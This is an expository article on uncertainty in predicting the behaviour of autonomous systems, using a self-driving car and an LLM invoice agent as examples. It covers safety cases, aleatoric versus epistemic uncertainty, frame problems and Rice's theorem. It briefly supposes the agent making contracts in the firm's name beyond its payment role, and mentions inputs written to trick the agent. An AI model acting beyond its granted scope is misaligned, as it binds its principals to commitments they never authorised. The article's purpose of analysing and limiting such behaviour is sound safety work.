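# Epistemic uncertainty in predicting the behaviour of autonomous and intelligent systems

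## What it means to predict the behaviour of an autonomous system

An autonomous system is a machine or program that selects its own actions in situations that its designers did not individually program or foresee. Examples include self-driving cars, inspection drones, care robots and programs that operate a computer for a user. People have to decide whether to approve, buy or ride in such a system before they have seen it act in most of the situations it will meet, so they depend on predictions of its behaviour. A complete prediction specifies which version of the system it covers, where the system will operate, for how long, and in how much detail its behaviour is predicted.

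### Automation and autonomy

*Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems*, an introductory guide from the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), distinguishes autonomous systems from automated ones. An automated machine, however elaborate, carries out responses that its designers prepared for circumstances they anticipated, whereas an autonomous system uses artificial intelligence to determine its own course of action and can respond to circumstances they did not anticipate. People want autonomous systems for this ability, but Dstl points out that it also makes the systems hard to be confident in.

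*Analysis and Design of Uncertain Cyber-Physical Systems* (Pinto, 2023) shows that behaviour becomes harder to predict when a machine takes over the job of interpreting goals from a human. In a traditional control system, such as one that holds a building at a set temperature, engineers bound the environment by limits on a few physical variables, and the operator can give only a finite set of commands. The controller works from an accurate model over short time scales, so its errors have known bounds. A person translates vaguer goals, such as "keep the tenants comfortable, but mind the bill", into settings. An autonomous system has to interpret both the situation and the goal itself, and designers can no longer bound either in advance. It also has to plan much further ahead, where its forecasts are less accurate.

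Some sources define "autonomy" more narrowly. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) cites the international standard ISO/IEC 22989, which reserves the word for a system that can modify its intended domain of use or its goal without outside intervention. A car that drives to the address its passenger typed in does neither, so it is not autonomous under that definition. *Closing the Gaps*, a white paper from the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS, prefers the term "levels of automation" because "autonomy" might suggest a system that adapts its own goals, and it opposes using such systems for safety-related tasks in open settings. The looser sense is more useful for questions of prediction, because prediction becomes difficult when a system meets situations its designers did not anticipate, which happens well before it can revise its own goals.

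Autonomy in this sense comes in degrees. *System Design in the Era of IoT* (Sifakis, 2018) treats the degree as the product of the environment's complexity, the mission's complexity, and the extent to which the system operates without human intervention.

### A car and a software agent

Two examples will recur. The first is an automated car that drives itself on certain motorways while its occupant reads. This is Level 4 on the scale of the engineering body SAE, which runs from 0 (no automation) to 5 (no human intervention anywhere). A Level 4 car can drive without an attentive driver, but only in limited areas or circumstances. Its software uses data from cameras and other sensors to identify lanes, vehicles and people, then chooses how to steer and brake.

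The other example is a software agent, which has no body. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (2026) describes an "agentic" system as one that pursues complex goals across multiple steps, often with external tools. Suppose a small firm gives such an agent, built around a language model, the job of paying the month's invoices. The agent reads the mailbox, opens files, runs commands and fills in payment forms, and nobody has told it what order to do these things in.

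Both have a policy, the rule that maps what the system observes to what it does. Engineers wrote some of the policy by hand, but most of it came from training, in which an algorithm adjusts the policy to fit examples or to earn a reward. The examples are therefore part of the specification. Dstl notes that training data may in effect include a requirement that nobody wrote down, such as slowing down when approaching an obstacle. In testing, the trained system is tried on cases kept out of training. Dstl compares testing on the training cases to giving a student the exam paper together with the answers. The test cases must still resemble the intended work, because otherwise the results don't show how well the system will do that work. Deployment is the release of the system into real use.

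The makers also state the operating conditions, the range of situations in which the system should work. Engineers of driverless vehicles call this the operational design domain, and *What is an intelligent system?* (2020) describes it as a set of constraints, such as geography, weather and traffic, under which the system is guaranteed to work correctly. For the car, the conditions might be named motorways, dry or lightly wet, by day. They are much harder to write down for the agent, because even if it works only in the firm's mailbox, anybody in the world can send mail there.

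Some systems are also adaptive, meaning that their behaviour changes with experience. Training changes the policy itself, and a few systems continue training after release. Others keep a fixed policy but store notes that they read later, so an agent that failed to open a supplier's file on Monday can take another route on Tuesday. Even a language model without stored memory responds to the text in its context, which by the fortieth step of a task includes the record of the previous thirty-nine.

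According to *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), the EU's AI Act of 2024 covers systems that may show "adaptiveness after deployment", which a recital explains as self-learning that lets a system change while in use. It is less clear whether an agent that combines a frozen model with a growing file of notes counts as self-learning, but the notes matter for predicting its next payment either way.

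### The four parts of a prediction

A usable prediction first specifies the version of the system. According to Dstl, testing gives confidence mainly in one combination of data, algorithm and hardware, and a change to any of them calls for more testing. Sifakis explains that regulators certify an aircraft as a product that nobody may then modify, so manufacturers buy and store enough microprocessors for an estimated 50 years of production. He contrasts this with Tesla, which at the time he wrote was changing its cars through monthly software updates. For the invoice agent, the version includes the language model, standing instructions, tools, permissions and saved notes. An update to the accounting program may also change the agent's behaviour, even if nobody changes the agent itself.

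The second part is the operating conditions. Dstl warns against expecting a system designed for American interstates to do well on British country roads. In Dstl's scheme, the inputs a system should expect in operation include those that arrive when a neighbouring component fails and those that an attacker has prepared. So anyone predicting how the car will behave on motorways in daylight must either include the case where one camera has mud on it or explicitly exclude it, and anyone predicting the agent's behaviour must specify whether the prediction holds for an email written to trick the agent.

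Then there is the time span. Reliability engineers describe the time $T$ at which a component fails by a distribution, which Pinto writes as

$$F(t) = P(T \le t),$$

the probability that the component has failed by time $t$. Without a $t$ there is no probability to state. If failures come at a constant rate $\lambda$ per hour, then $F(t) = 1 - e^{-\lambda t}$. Sifakis gives a rate of the order of $10^{-9}$ failures per hour as the standard for aircraft, and says that systems built on a "best-effort" basis may manage only $10^{-4}$. The second figure sounds small too, and for an hour's use it is: one chance in ten thousand. Over 1,000 hours it comes to about 9.5%. A thousand such systems running an hour a day for a year would produce some 36 failures between them, where the aircraft rate would give roughly one chance in 2,700 of seeing any. The arithmetic also assumes that the rate stays constant,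 which is a reasonable assumption only while the version and the conditions do.

Finally, predictions differ in their level of detail. A prediction may specify the exact act (the car will steer two degrees left at this instant), a property of everything the system does (the car never leaves its lane without signalling), or a rate of failure. The chance of success in a particular case is less detailed than the exact act but more detailed than the rate. *PredictaBoard* (2025), a benchmark for predicting the scores of language models, formalises this as an "assessor", a function that takes a single problem and returns the probability that the model's answer will be valid. The problems, systems and users in its formal model all have a time index, because any of them may change.

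*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) argues that it often makes more sense to predict performance, safety or some other indicator of whether the outcome is acceptable than to predict the full trace of behaviour. It also notes that systems with the same expected performance can differ in how predictable they are, a difference that average scores hide. For example, two invoice agents might each get 90 invoices in 100 right. The first fails only on the ten in foreign currency, while the second's ten failures have no pattern that anyone can find. The first agent's owner can route foreign invoices to a clerk, but the second's can only expect about one invoice in ten to go wrong.

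### Predictable at one level, opaque at another

Nobody can predict an autonomous car's exact steering ten minutes from now, because it depends on traffic that does not yet exist, but its top speed may be predictable. If a simple conventional component between the learned software and the motor cuts power above 110 km/h, an engineer who has checked that component can be sure of the limit on a level road while knowing almost nothing about what the learned software will request. An operator with a long record of an unchanged car under unchanged conditions may also be able to estimate its rate of minor faults fairly well, without being able to say which trip will have one.

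A coarse prediction can be harder to make than an exact one. Suppose we save the invoice agent's complete state, turn off the randomness in how its model picks words, and run the next step on two copies. Both copies will probably issue the same command, although *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists tiny variations in computer arithmetic among the known reasons why identical runs diverge. So running the program can be enough to predict the agent's exact action on one input we already have. The statement "it never pays the same invoice twice" covers every mailbox the agent might ever face, so a single rerun is far from enough to establish it.

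### The system's uncertainty and ours

Autonomous systems estimate the state of the world from noisy sensors and simplified internal models, such as a car's model of the road, as Pinto describes. Their software often attaches probabilities to these estimates. This uncertainty about the world is different from the uncertainty people have about the system when they judge it. Discussions of "uncertainty in AI" easily confuse the two, although either can be high when the other is low.

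Suppose a self-driving car comes up behind a lorry whose rear doors carry a life-size photograph of an empty road. The vision software may assign 99% to "clear road" or 99% to "lorry". Engineers who have never tested anything similar do not know which, so they do not know whether the car will brake. The software's confidence is high in both cases, so it does not help them predict this. In thick fog, the same software spreads its probabilities over a dozen things that the grey shape ahead might be. But if the engineers built in a rule that makes the car slow down and pull over whenever its estimates become this poor, and have checked that the rule works, they can predict quite well what the car will do, even though the software is highly uncertain about what is ahead.

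*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* uses "predictability" to mean a system's ability to recognise when it is likely to fail, while *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* uses it to mean the extent to which outcomes can be anticipated at all. The first can help with the second, because if an agent's reported doubts track its mistakes, its owner can have it stop and ask when the doubts are high. But someone outside the system has to establish whether the doubts track the mistakes for that version of the agent and those conditions. The outsider's uncertainty is largely epistemic, meaning a lack of knowledge about a fact, although chance and badly chosen categories also play a part.

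### Grounds for a prediction

Assurance means providing justified confidence that a system has a stated property, such as acceptable safety. It is not a guarantee, which is why Dstl distinguishes it from "ensurance". For large systems, the evidence usually goes into a safety case, which *INSYTE* (Porter, Calinescu and colleagues, 2025) defines as an evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. Some of the evidence comes from how the developers worked and some from trials of the finished product. Dstl wants the case to include attempts to make the system misbehave, and adds that people who find no negative evidence have probably not looked hard enough. A safety case might claim that a car running this software release will unintentionally leave its lane less than once in ten million hours on these motorways in daylight over the coming year. This claim contains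 all four parts of the prediction, and the argument may fail at any of them.

How hard it is to support a claim like that varies a great deal between systems, and a single scale of autonomy is a poor guide to it. Porter and colleagues note that a Level 3 car keeps a human in reserve while a Level 3 ship, on one maritime scale, does not, and that people may take a low level for low risk when the system's other features say otherwise. Their INSYTE framework scores a system from 0 to 5 on eight dimensions instead:

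| What the dimensions describe | Dimensions |
|---|---|
| Design | Underspecification (how little of the method the designers spelled out); adaptiveness |
| Functionality | Breadth (range of tasks); depth (complexity of each task) |
| Operating environment | Diversity; dynamism (how often, how fast and how much it changes) |
| Independence from human control | Independence from intervention; independence from oversight |

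The first label, "underspecification", also has a narrower meaning in machine learning, where it describes many learned policies fitting the same data equally well. On INSYTE's scales, the motorway car would probably score low on breadth and high on dynamism. The invoice agent would score near the top on underspecification, and also on diversity once it can browse the web. In safety-critical fields, Porter and colleagues expect systems that score low on dimensions such as underspecification and dynamism to bring less uncertainty and be easier to control than systems that score high. They also warn that even expert users are unlikely to be able to check a system of great depth in real time, which weakens any safety case that relies on a person monitoring the system. In their account, danger often comes from combinations, such as an adaptive system with varied outputs in a changing environment,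 so adding up the scores would miss some of it.

INSYTE is best read as a checklist of reasons for caution. Sixteen researchers and practitioners tried it on systems from their own fields, and fifteen saw a use for it. The trial measured how easy and useful they found it, but whether high-scoring systems surprise their operators more often remains untested. One participant found adaptiveness hard to score because it shows only after the system has met something unexpected. Porter and colleagues replied that users should score the system as its makers intend it to operate. This makes scoring possible, but the adaptiveness score then reflects the makers' intention, and nobody knows before deployment how well the system will fulfil it.

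## Epistemic, aleatoric and ontological uncertainty

Epistemic uncertainty is a lack of knowledge about a fact, such as whether a self-driving car's software mistakes the photograph on a lorry's doors for open road. Aleatoric uncertainty is whatever is represented as chance in a given model, and it remains even for someone who knows everything else in that model. In most models of a car journey, a stone that flies up and cracks the camera cover would count as chance. Ontological uncertainty is doubt about whether the model itself has the right variables, categories and possible outcomes. For example, the engineers' list of hazards may not include what eventually goes wrong.

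"Aleatoric" (engineers often write "aleatory") comes from the Latin *alea*, a game of dice, and "epistemic" from the Greek *episteme*, knowledge. The two kinds of uncertainty usually occur together. Engineers who design a building for wind treat the gusts as chance, but they estimate how often strong gusts come from a limited run of weather records. *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* points out that their model of the chance process therefore rests on incomplete knowledge. *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management* (2026) notes that more data can improve the estimate of a probability distribution without changing the variability itself. For example, ten million kilometres of fleet records would show fairly exactly how often stones crack camera covers, but would not help predict which trip it will happen on.

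### From games of chance to earthquake hazards

People have used probability in both senses almost since the theory began, a history the philosopher Ian Hacking traced in 1975. Fox and Ulkumen (2011), who draw on Hacking, give two examples from Blaise Pascal. Pascal and Pierre de Fermat worked out how to divide the stakes of an interrupted game of chance, where the outcome can differ each time the game is played under similar conditions. Shortly afterwards, Pascal presented belief in God as a wager. God either exists or does not, and there is nothing to repeat, so a probability in that wager can only describe the bettor's lack of knowledge.

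The economist Frank Knight made a different distinction in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), using "risk" for what people can measure and "uncertainty" for what they cannot. Decision theorists adopted the terms. For them, a person decides under risk when they know the possible outcomes and their probabilities, and under uncertainty when the probabilities are missing or too imprecise. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* remarks that, strictly speaking, the only clear cases of risk seem to be textbook dice and coins stipulated to be fair. By that standard, almost every question about an autonomous system falls under uncertainty.

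Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty differs from the distinction between chance and ignorance. Whether the chip in a particular car is defective is already settled, so doubt about it is epistemic. But if one in a thousand chips from that factory is defective, the doubt can be given a probability and counts as risk. Knight's uncertainty is also not quite the same as ontological uncertainty, although writers often equate them, because he seems to have assumed that people know the possible events and lack only their probabilities.

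Engineers built the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty into their working methods. A US expert group on earthquake hazards, the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee, told analysts to treat the two separately throughout a calculation and to show users the epistemic part in full. According to the National Academies' *Treatment of Uncertainty*, analysts who followed this advice would spend much of a project, perhaps most of it, on handling uncertainty. Machine learning researchers adopted the distinction later. According to Hüllermeier and Waegeman's *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019), researchers in the field had long treated uncertainty as nearly synonymous with probability, until practical applications and safety requirements gave them reasons to separate the two types.

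### The line between chance and ignorance depends on the model

*Aleatory or epistemic?* (Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, 2009) gives a practical criterion. An uncertainty is epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it, by gathering more data or refining the model, and aleatory if the modeller sees none. Two modellers can therefore classify the same uncertainty differently without either being wrong.

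Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*, restate the argument with a coin toss. People normally treat the result as chance, but someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict which face it will land on with better than even odds. For that person, the uncertainty is epistemic. In practice, this would require extremely precise measurements. According to physics literature quoted in *Positivism in Newtonian Mechanics* (2024), a tossed coin obeys deterministic equations, but practically any error in the starting conditions can make the result uncertain. A modeller without such precise measurements is therefore right to call the toss aleatoric.

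Whether an uncertainty counts as aleatoric or epistemic can also change with time. A guard on duty can do nothing on the spot about whether a radiation detector will give a false alarm tonight, so to the guard it is a matter of chance, but more testing of the detector can address the uncertainty later (National Academies, *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism*, 2023). But in standard quantum mechanics, no richer model makes radioactive decay predictable. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali, 2026) therefore distinguishes uncertainty that is irreducible within a chosen model from uncertainty that is irreducible by physical law. Hardly any of the uncertainty about a car's software is irreducible by physical law.

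Suppose the car's makers freeze its learned policy at release and the policy runs deterministically, so the same sensor readings and internal state always produce the same command. Testers drive the car towards a stationary lorry a hundred times on wet roads at dusk, and it issues the command to brake on 97 of them. If their model describes every trial only as "wet, dusk, lorry", the other three look like chance. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) defines aleatoric uncertainty as $\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid x)$, the variance in the outcome $Y$ that remains once the recorded inputs $x$ are fixed. Here that is $0.97 \times 0.03$, or about 0.029. If $x$ is instead the complete record of sensor readings and internal state, the variance is zero, because the policy is deterministic. The scenes differed in some way that the testers' description didn't include, perhaps in a reflection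 or the angle of the lorry.

The 3% therefore describes the software together with the mix of wet, dusky scenes in those hundred trials, not the software alone. On a road with shinier signs, the figure may rise even if the code stays the same.

The invoice agent's language model picks its words at random, but a generator usually calculates these picks from a starting number, the seed. Somebody who had the seed and the agent's complete state could work out the next command through a long calculation. Uncertainty about the result of a fully specified computation that nobody has carried out is called logical uncertainty.

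The labels still matter. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen warn that epistemic uncertainties may introduce dependence among random events, and that analysts may overlook this dependence if they model the uncertainty as the wrong kind. Suppose 100 cars run the same software and will all pass a new type of road sign tomorrow, and the engineers think there is a 1% chance of a misreading. If each car misreads the sign independently with probability 1%, the chance that none does is $0.99^{100}$, about 37%, and a few errors would be unsurprising. If instead one unknown fact about the shared software determines whether they all misread it, the chance of no errors is 99% and the chance of a hundred is 1%. The expected number of errors is one in both cases, but a recovery service that has planned for one or two stranded cars can cope with the independent errors and not with a hundred at once.

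### The standard decomposition

Researchers in machine learning often put numbers on the two kinds with entropy, a measure of how spread out a probability distribution is:

$$H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y).$$

For an outcome with two possibilities, entropy is one bit at fifty-fifty, about 0.47 bits at ninety-ten, and zero when one outcome is certain. Let $Y$ be the outcome to predict, $J$ a hidden fact that bears on it, and $D$ the data collected so far. Then

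$$\underbrace{H(Y \mid D)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{H(Y \mid J, D)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I(J; Y \mid D)}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

The left side is the uncertainty about the outcome given the data. The aleatoric term is the entropy we should expect to remain if we learned the hidden fact $J$. The epistemic term is the mutual information, in bits, between $J$ and the outcome, which is the average amount by which learning one would reduce the entropy of the other. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues describe mutual information as the expected information gain of an experiment, which here would be finding out $J$.

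Suppose the firm with the invoice agent takes on a Swiss supplier, which writes large sums with apostrophes on its invoices. The owner thinks there is a 50% chance that the agent has learned to read this format. The agent gets 90% of such invoices right if it has learned the format and 10% if it has not. Before any trial, the owner's probability that the next invoice comes out right is therefore 50%, so the total uncertainty is one bit. If the owner found out whether the agent had learned the format, the probability would become 90% or 10%, with an entropy of 0.47 bits either way. So 0.47 bits of the uncertainty are aleatoric and the remaining 0.53 are epistemic.

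Haußmann and colleagues split variance in the same way. If a correct payment counts as 1 and an error as 0, the total variance in this example is 0.25, of which 0.09 is aleatoric and 0.16 epistemic. The epistemic share is 53% by entropy and 64% by variance, so a statement such as "most of our uncertainty is epistemic" means little unless the reader knows which measure was used.

The split also depends on the choice of $J$. If $J$ covers only whether the agent can read apostrophes, the remaining misreadings count as aleatoric. If $J$ covers the agent's complete state, its seed and the exact text of the next invoice, the aleatoric term falls to zero. The equation has no term for the possibility that $Y$ leaves out what the agent will actually do.

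### Does more data remove epistemic uncertainty?

Textbooks and surveys often define epistemic uncertainty as the part of uncertainty that more data removes. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) says that no extra information would help a language model predict a fair coin, but that more data may reduce uncertainty that comes from lack of knowledge. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on classifiers, says that epistemic uncertainty is expected "to shrink as we observe more training data", though it adds that measuring extra features can also reduce the supposedly irreducible part. The usual source for the definition is Alex Kendall and Yarin Gal (2017), who describe epistemic uncertainty as "uncertainty which can be explained away given enough data".

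The preprint *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) shows that this definition can contradict the mutual-information measure. In its counterexample, a system operates in two conditions, 0 and 1. Its output in condition 1 is a fixed hidden value $J$, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Its output in condition 0 is a fair coin flip, regardless of $J$. The task is to predict the system's output in condition 1 from tests run only in condition 0.

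Before any tests, there is one bit of uncertainty about that output. By the standard measure it is all epistemic, because anyone who knew $J$ would know the output. Tests in condition 0 don't reduce this uncertainty, however many are run. Any particular sequence of $n$ results has probability $2^{-n}$ whether $J$ is 0 or 1, so Bayes' theorem leaves the odds at fifty-fifty. A single observation in condition 1 removes the uncertainty completely.

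The common definition would class this bit of uncertainty as aleatoric, because more of the same data never reduces it, but the aleatoric term in the decomposition is zero.

One might suspect that the result depends on the total separation of the two conditions, so Young also works out a version with noise and some overlap. Let the output in condition 1 differ from $J$ with probability $\varepsilon$, and let a fraction $\eta$ of the tests fall in condition 1 by chance. The epistemic uncertainty then does shrink, but at least a quarter of the initial amount remains, on average, as long as

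$$n\,\eta\,(1-2\varepsilon)^2 \le \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

With noise of 0.1 and one test in 10,000 falling in condition 1, the inequality holds up to about 7,800 tests. A quarter is a cautious figure, because there is about a 46% chance that none of those 7,800 tests falls in condition 1. In that case the testers learn nothing relevant, so on average at least 46% of the uncertainty remains. If they instead test condition 1 deliberately, with the same noise, the first test cuts the epistemic uncertainty from 0.53 bits to about 0.21 on average, and ten tests bring it below 0.01.

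More data can even increase the epistemic term. Young gives an exact formula for the expected reduction that an observation $Z$ brings:

$$\Delta = I(J; Z \mid D) - I(J; Z \mid Y, D).$$

The quantity $\Delta$ is the information that $Z$ carries about the hidden fact, minus the information it would still carry to somebody who knew the outcome. For example, the hidden fact $J$ and the outcome $Y$ could be two fair coins under separate cups. Knowing $J$ would not help anyone guess $Y$, so the decomposition treats the uncertainty about $Y$ as wholly aleatoric. Then a sensor reports that the coins match. The total uncertainty about $Y$ is still one bit, but looking at $J$ would now resolve it, so the whole bit has become epistemic and $\Delta$ is minus one. Young found a milder increase in a simulation of curves whose hidden scale differed only outside the sampled range. The epistemic term rose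 by about a quarter as the number of observations inside the range went from 2 to 32. Such an increase does not mean that the observers know less than before. In the coin example, it happens because they have learned that looking at $J$ would reveal $Y$.

Young concludes that whether an uncertainty is reducible depends on which ways of gathering data are permitted, and divides uncertainty into three parts. Aleatoric uncertainty remains even for someone who knows $J$. Sample-reducible epistemic uncertainty goes away with more data of the kind already in use. Mechanism-reducible epistemic uncertainty goes away only with data from a different source. A year earlier, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues had made the related point that the boundary between epistemic and effectively aleatoric uncertainty depends on the experiments available. A manufacturer with a test track may therefore be able to reduce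 an uncertainty about a car that an insurer who sees only accident reports from approved motorways cannot. Some uncertainties may be irreducible for both, because nobody will stage a real pile-up with people inside the cars.

Young anticipates the objection that nobody takes the definition literally. According to this objection, most practitioners, if asked, would say that some data could in principle reduce epistemic uncertainty, and the two-condition example does not contradict that. The objection has considerable merit. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's criterion already allows for refining the model as well as collecting data. Haußmann and colleagues class doubt about a new domain as epistemic, while noting that a larger sample from the old domain does not remove it. The theorem therefore refutes only the narrow wording of the definition.

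Young replies that the narrow definition is built into tools, whatever their makers profess. Some systems respond to every uncertain input by collecting more of the usual data, and some validation methods accept an uncertainty estimate because it falls as the dataset grows. This seems right, and it also applies to road testing. A company that responds to every doubt about its car by driving another million kilometres on the same dry motorways is relying on the narrow definition, even if its engineers would say they reject it.

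The example exaggerates in two other respects. First, the uncertainty is a full bit only because the starting odds are fifty-fifty. At 99 to 1 it would be only 0.08 bits, though tests in condition 0 would still do nothing to reduce it. Second, behaviour in one real condition usually gives some information about behaviour in another. A car that copes with light mist probably has a better chance in fog than one that doesn't. How much better depends on how learned policies carry over to new conditions, which cannot be determined from tests in light mist alone.

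### Doubt about the frame

Dividing epistemic uncertainty into two kinds solves some of the problems with the aleatoric–epistemic distinction, but not all of them. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) quotes a complaint by Bickford Smith and colleagues that researchers want to define many concepts, but the aleatoric–epistemic view "fundamentally only has capacity for two". For example, the view does not cover the possibility that the model leaves out something important.

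Fauriat (2026), in *The frame problem in quantitative practice*, calls the chosen set of variables, categories and model types the "frame". Fauriat discloses that a language model generated the paper's prose, though the argument draws on an older literature. An error bar expresses uncertainty within a frame, and anything the frame omits cannot widen the bar because it never enters the calculation. One of Fauriat's examples is the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers used models that took too little account of how the O-ring seals would behave at launch temperatures outside the calibrated range. Another is the turkey, familiar from discussions of induction, that grows more confident every morning that it will be fed, until the day before the holiday. Its statistics are sound, but they have no category for the farmer's plan to kill it.

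For the invoice agent, an analyst might list four outcomes for each invoice (paid correctly, paid wrongly, paid twice and not paid) and carefully estimate the probability of each. The agent might then answer a supplier's reminder by agreeing to new payment terms in the firm's name. This falls outside the four outcomes, because the analyst had considered only how the agent might handle payments, not whether it could make contracts.

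Adding a fifth outcome, "something else", with a probability of 2% would make the probabilities add up and is better than pretending the list is complete, but it does little more, because "something else" doesn't specify what would happen. Updating a hypothesis with Bayes' theorem requires the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and nobody can say how likely a month without incident is if something unspecified is going to go wrong. The owner also can't use the 2% to decide what to insure against or which permission to withdraw from the agent. Fauriat argues more generally that any formal method for measuring the inadequacy of frames would need its own variables and categories, and would therefore be another frame.

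### The Bayesian reply

Many statisticians think this sorting gives too much weight to the source of an uncertainty. On the Bayesian view, a probability is a rational degree of belief, and a person can have one about anything. Bruno de Finetti, the Italian statistician who took this view furthest, wrote "PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST", meaning that it does not exist outside people's heads. He thought it mattered only that we cannot foresee the result with certainty, whether because we do not know the laws, there are none, we cannot do the calculation or we cannot get the data.

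*It's all in your head* (Fowlie, 2026) illustrates the view with a program that prints either 0 or 1. The program may calculate the 10,000th binary digit of pi, or it may use a source of randomness. Someone who has to bet on the next output and knows nothing more is uncertain either way. This account still includes chance, as a long-run frequency. Our degree of belief about the next run should equal that frequency if we know it, know nothing else relevant to the case, and regard the runs as exchangeable, meaning that their order makes no difference to our probabilities.

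This is persuasive for a single event. A person who is unsure whether a coin is fair and is about to see it tossed once has both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. *The use of multiple models within an organisation* (2020) observes that the two combine into a single uncertainty about the result. A passenger deciding whether to get into the car this morning is in much the same position.

*The role of epistemic uncertainty in risk analysis* argues that the prominence of probability theory has blurred the difference between variability and missing information. A single probability does blur it, but a full set of Bayesian beliefs does not. If Fowlie's program is run ten times and calculates a digit of pi, all ten outputs will agree, whereas ten fair random bits all agree only once in 512 attempts. The same distinction applies to the hundred cars at the new road sign. Beliefs also differ in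 how they respond to evidence. Someone who has seen 10,000 tosses, half of them heads, and someone who considers every possible bias equally likely both start at 50% for heads on the next toss. After both see three heads, the first is still barely above 50%, while the second has moved to 80%. A Bayesian can therefore express the distinction between chance and ignorance through joint probabilities and through how beliefs change, without needing two kinds of probability.

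The reply works less well for ontological uncertainty. A Bayesian can assign a probability to "something not on our list will go wrong this year", and may have grounds for it if similar lists have failed before. That probability is useful for deciding how much money to keep in reserve. But people can't assign a probability to a specific proposition they haven't formulated, and nobody at the firm had formulated the proposition that the agent would agree to new payment terms. Bayesian methods are for distributing belief over possibilities people have already thought of, so people have to find new possibilities some other way.

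Engineers have not settled what their probabilities mean. *Interpretation of probability in structural safety* (2025) still discusses how closely calculated reliabilities should be expected to match observed failures.

### What each kind asks for

Suppose the motorway car brakes hard twelve times in a million kilometres for no visible reason. A team that treats these events as chance will try to bound their rate, here about 1.2 per 100,000 km, and decide whether it is acceptable. The team might also make the car leave a longer gap to the vehicle ahead or warn the one behind sooner. This response is sensible as long as the car's version and its mix of roads stay the same, and more driving of the same sort makes the estimate more precise.

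Another team might ask what the twelve events have in common. If it finds in the logs that eleven happened under overhead sign gantries, it will learn very little from driving more kilometres on ordinary stretches. It needs evidence from repeated runs under a gantry on a test track, simulated scenes in which only the gantry changes, or a count of the gantries in the training data. It may then be able to correct the fault or keep the car off certain roads.

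The twelve events may also have nothing in common in the logs. Then one of the engineers, driving home, notices how low the sun is and remembers that the logs don't record the sun's position. Analysing the existing columns would not have produced this idea. The model needs a new variable, and suggestions for new variables tend to come from outside the model. Fauriat therefore recommends adversarial review, exploration and "pre-mortems", in which a team imagines that the project has already failed and asks what caused it. Once the logs include the sun's angle, doubt about its effect is ordinary epistemic uncertainty, and the team can test for it.

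A team often will not know which of these situations it is in. PNNL, a US national laboratory, had a similar difficulty with a safety analysis built on a deterministic physical model, where it was hard to tell whether an input's uncertainty was aleatory at all. In its report, PNNL examined whether the study's conclusions would hold if the analysts sorted the uncertainties differently. The team with the braking car can do the same. If it would keep the car off the road whether the twelve events were due to chance or a hidden fault, it can do so now and look for the cause later.

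## Deducing behaviour from the program

Suppose the firm with the invoice agent has a complete copy of it, including the program code, the standing instructions, the saved notes and the language model's weights (the numbers adjusted in training). The firm may still not know whether the agent will ever delete a file. The agent's behaviour follows from its program and inputs, but the firm has to work out what that behaviour will be. For some questions, no general method of doing this exists, and for many more, the known methods take too long.

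### Rice's theorem

The best-known limit comes from Henry Gordon Rice's 1951 doctoral dissertation. It concerns semantic properties of programs, which depend only on what a program does when it runs. Returning 0 for some input is a semantic property, whereas containing an if-statement is a property of the program's text. Rice proved that any semantic property that some programs have and others lack is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program has it.

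The theorem is about a program's outputs, but deleting a file is an action. *The Two Boundaries* (McCann, 2026) applies the theorem to actions by counting a record of everything the program did to the outside world as part of its output. If two programs have identical outputs and records, either both delete files or neither does, so "never deletes a file" is a semantic property.

The proof rests on the halting problem, the question of whether a given program, started on a given input, ever finishes. Alan Turing had shown in the 1930s that no algorithm answers this correctly in every case. If one did, a programmer could use it to write a contrary program that takes another program's text and checks whether that program finishes when given its own text. The contrary program would then run forever if the answer is yes and finish if the answer is no. Given its own text, it would finish if and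 only if it did not finish, which is impossible.

Now suppose somebody offers a checker that reads any agent's code and correctly reports whether the agent will ever delete a file. Take any program $a$ and any input $i$, and write a small agent $t$ that works in two steps:

1. It runs $a$ on $i$ in a sealed simulation, where nothing that $a$ does can affect a real file.
2. If that run finishes, it deletes a file.

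Agent $t$ deletes a file if and only if program $a$ finishes on input $i$. The checker's verdict on $t$ would therefore settle whether $a$ finishes. Since anyone can build such an agent for any program and input, the checker would solve the halting problem, which no program can do, so the checker cannot exist. Replacing the file deletion in $t$ with an email to a stranger shows that no checker can exist for "never emails a stranger" either.

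The limit is one-sided. If an agent deletes a file on some input, a person who tries every input for longer and longer runs will eventually see it happen. But no general method can confirm, for every agent that never deletes a file, that it never will.

### What the theorem leaves open

Rice's theorem rules out a method that works for all programs, but it does not rule out proving how a particular program behaves. For example, if an agent's code has no way of reaching the file system, a reader can establish that it deletes no files.

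Individual programs can still be very hard to judge. For example, a program could list every proof from the standard axioms of set theory and delete a file if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. If the axioms are consistent, the program never deletes anything, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no one can prove this from the axioms. This program has no practical use, and Rice's theorem gives no estimate of how many useful programs are as hard to judge.

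A checker can also avoid the theorem's limit by sometimes returning "unknown". Many compilers similarly reject any program they cannot show to be free of certain errors, including some harmless programs. Programmers then learn to write code the compiler can verify.

Another approach is to restrict what the agent can do. In McCann's design, the agent's program only produces requests, in a fixed format, and a separate gate carries out those that are permitted. The gate doesn't need to predict the program's behaviour because it can easily look up whether each request is permitted. If the invoice agent has no permission to delete, the gate blocks every delete command, whatever reasoning led to it.

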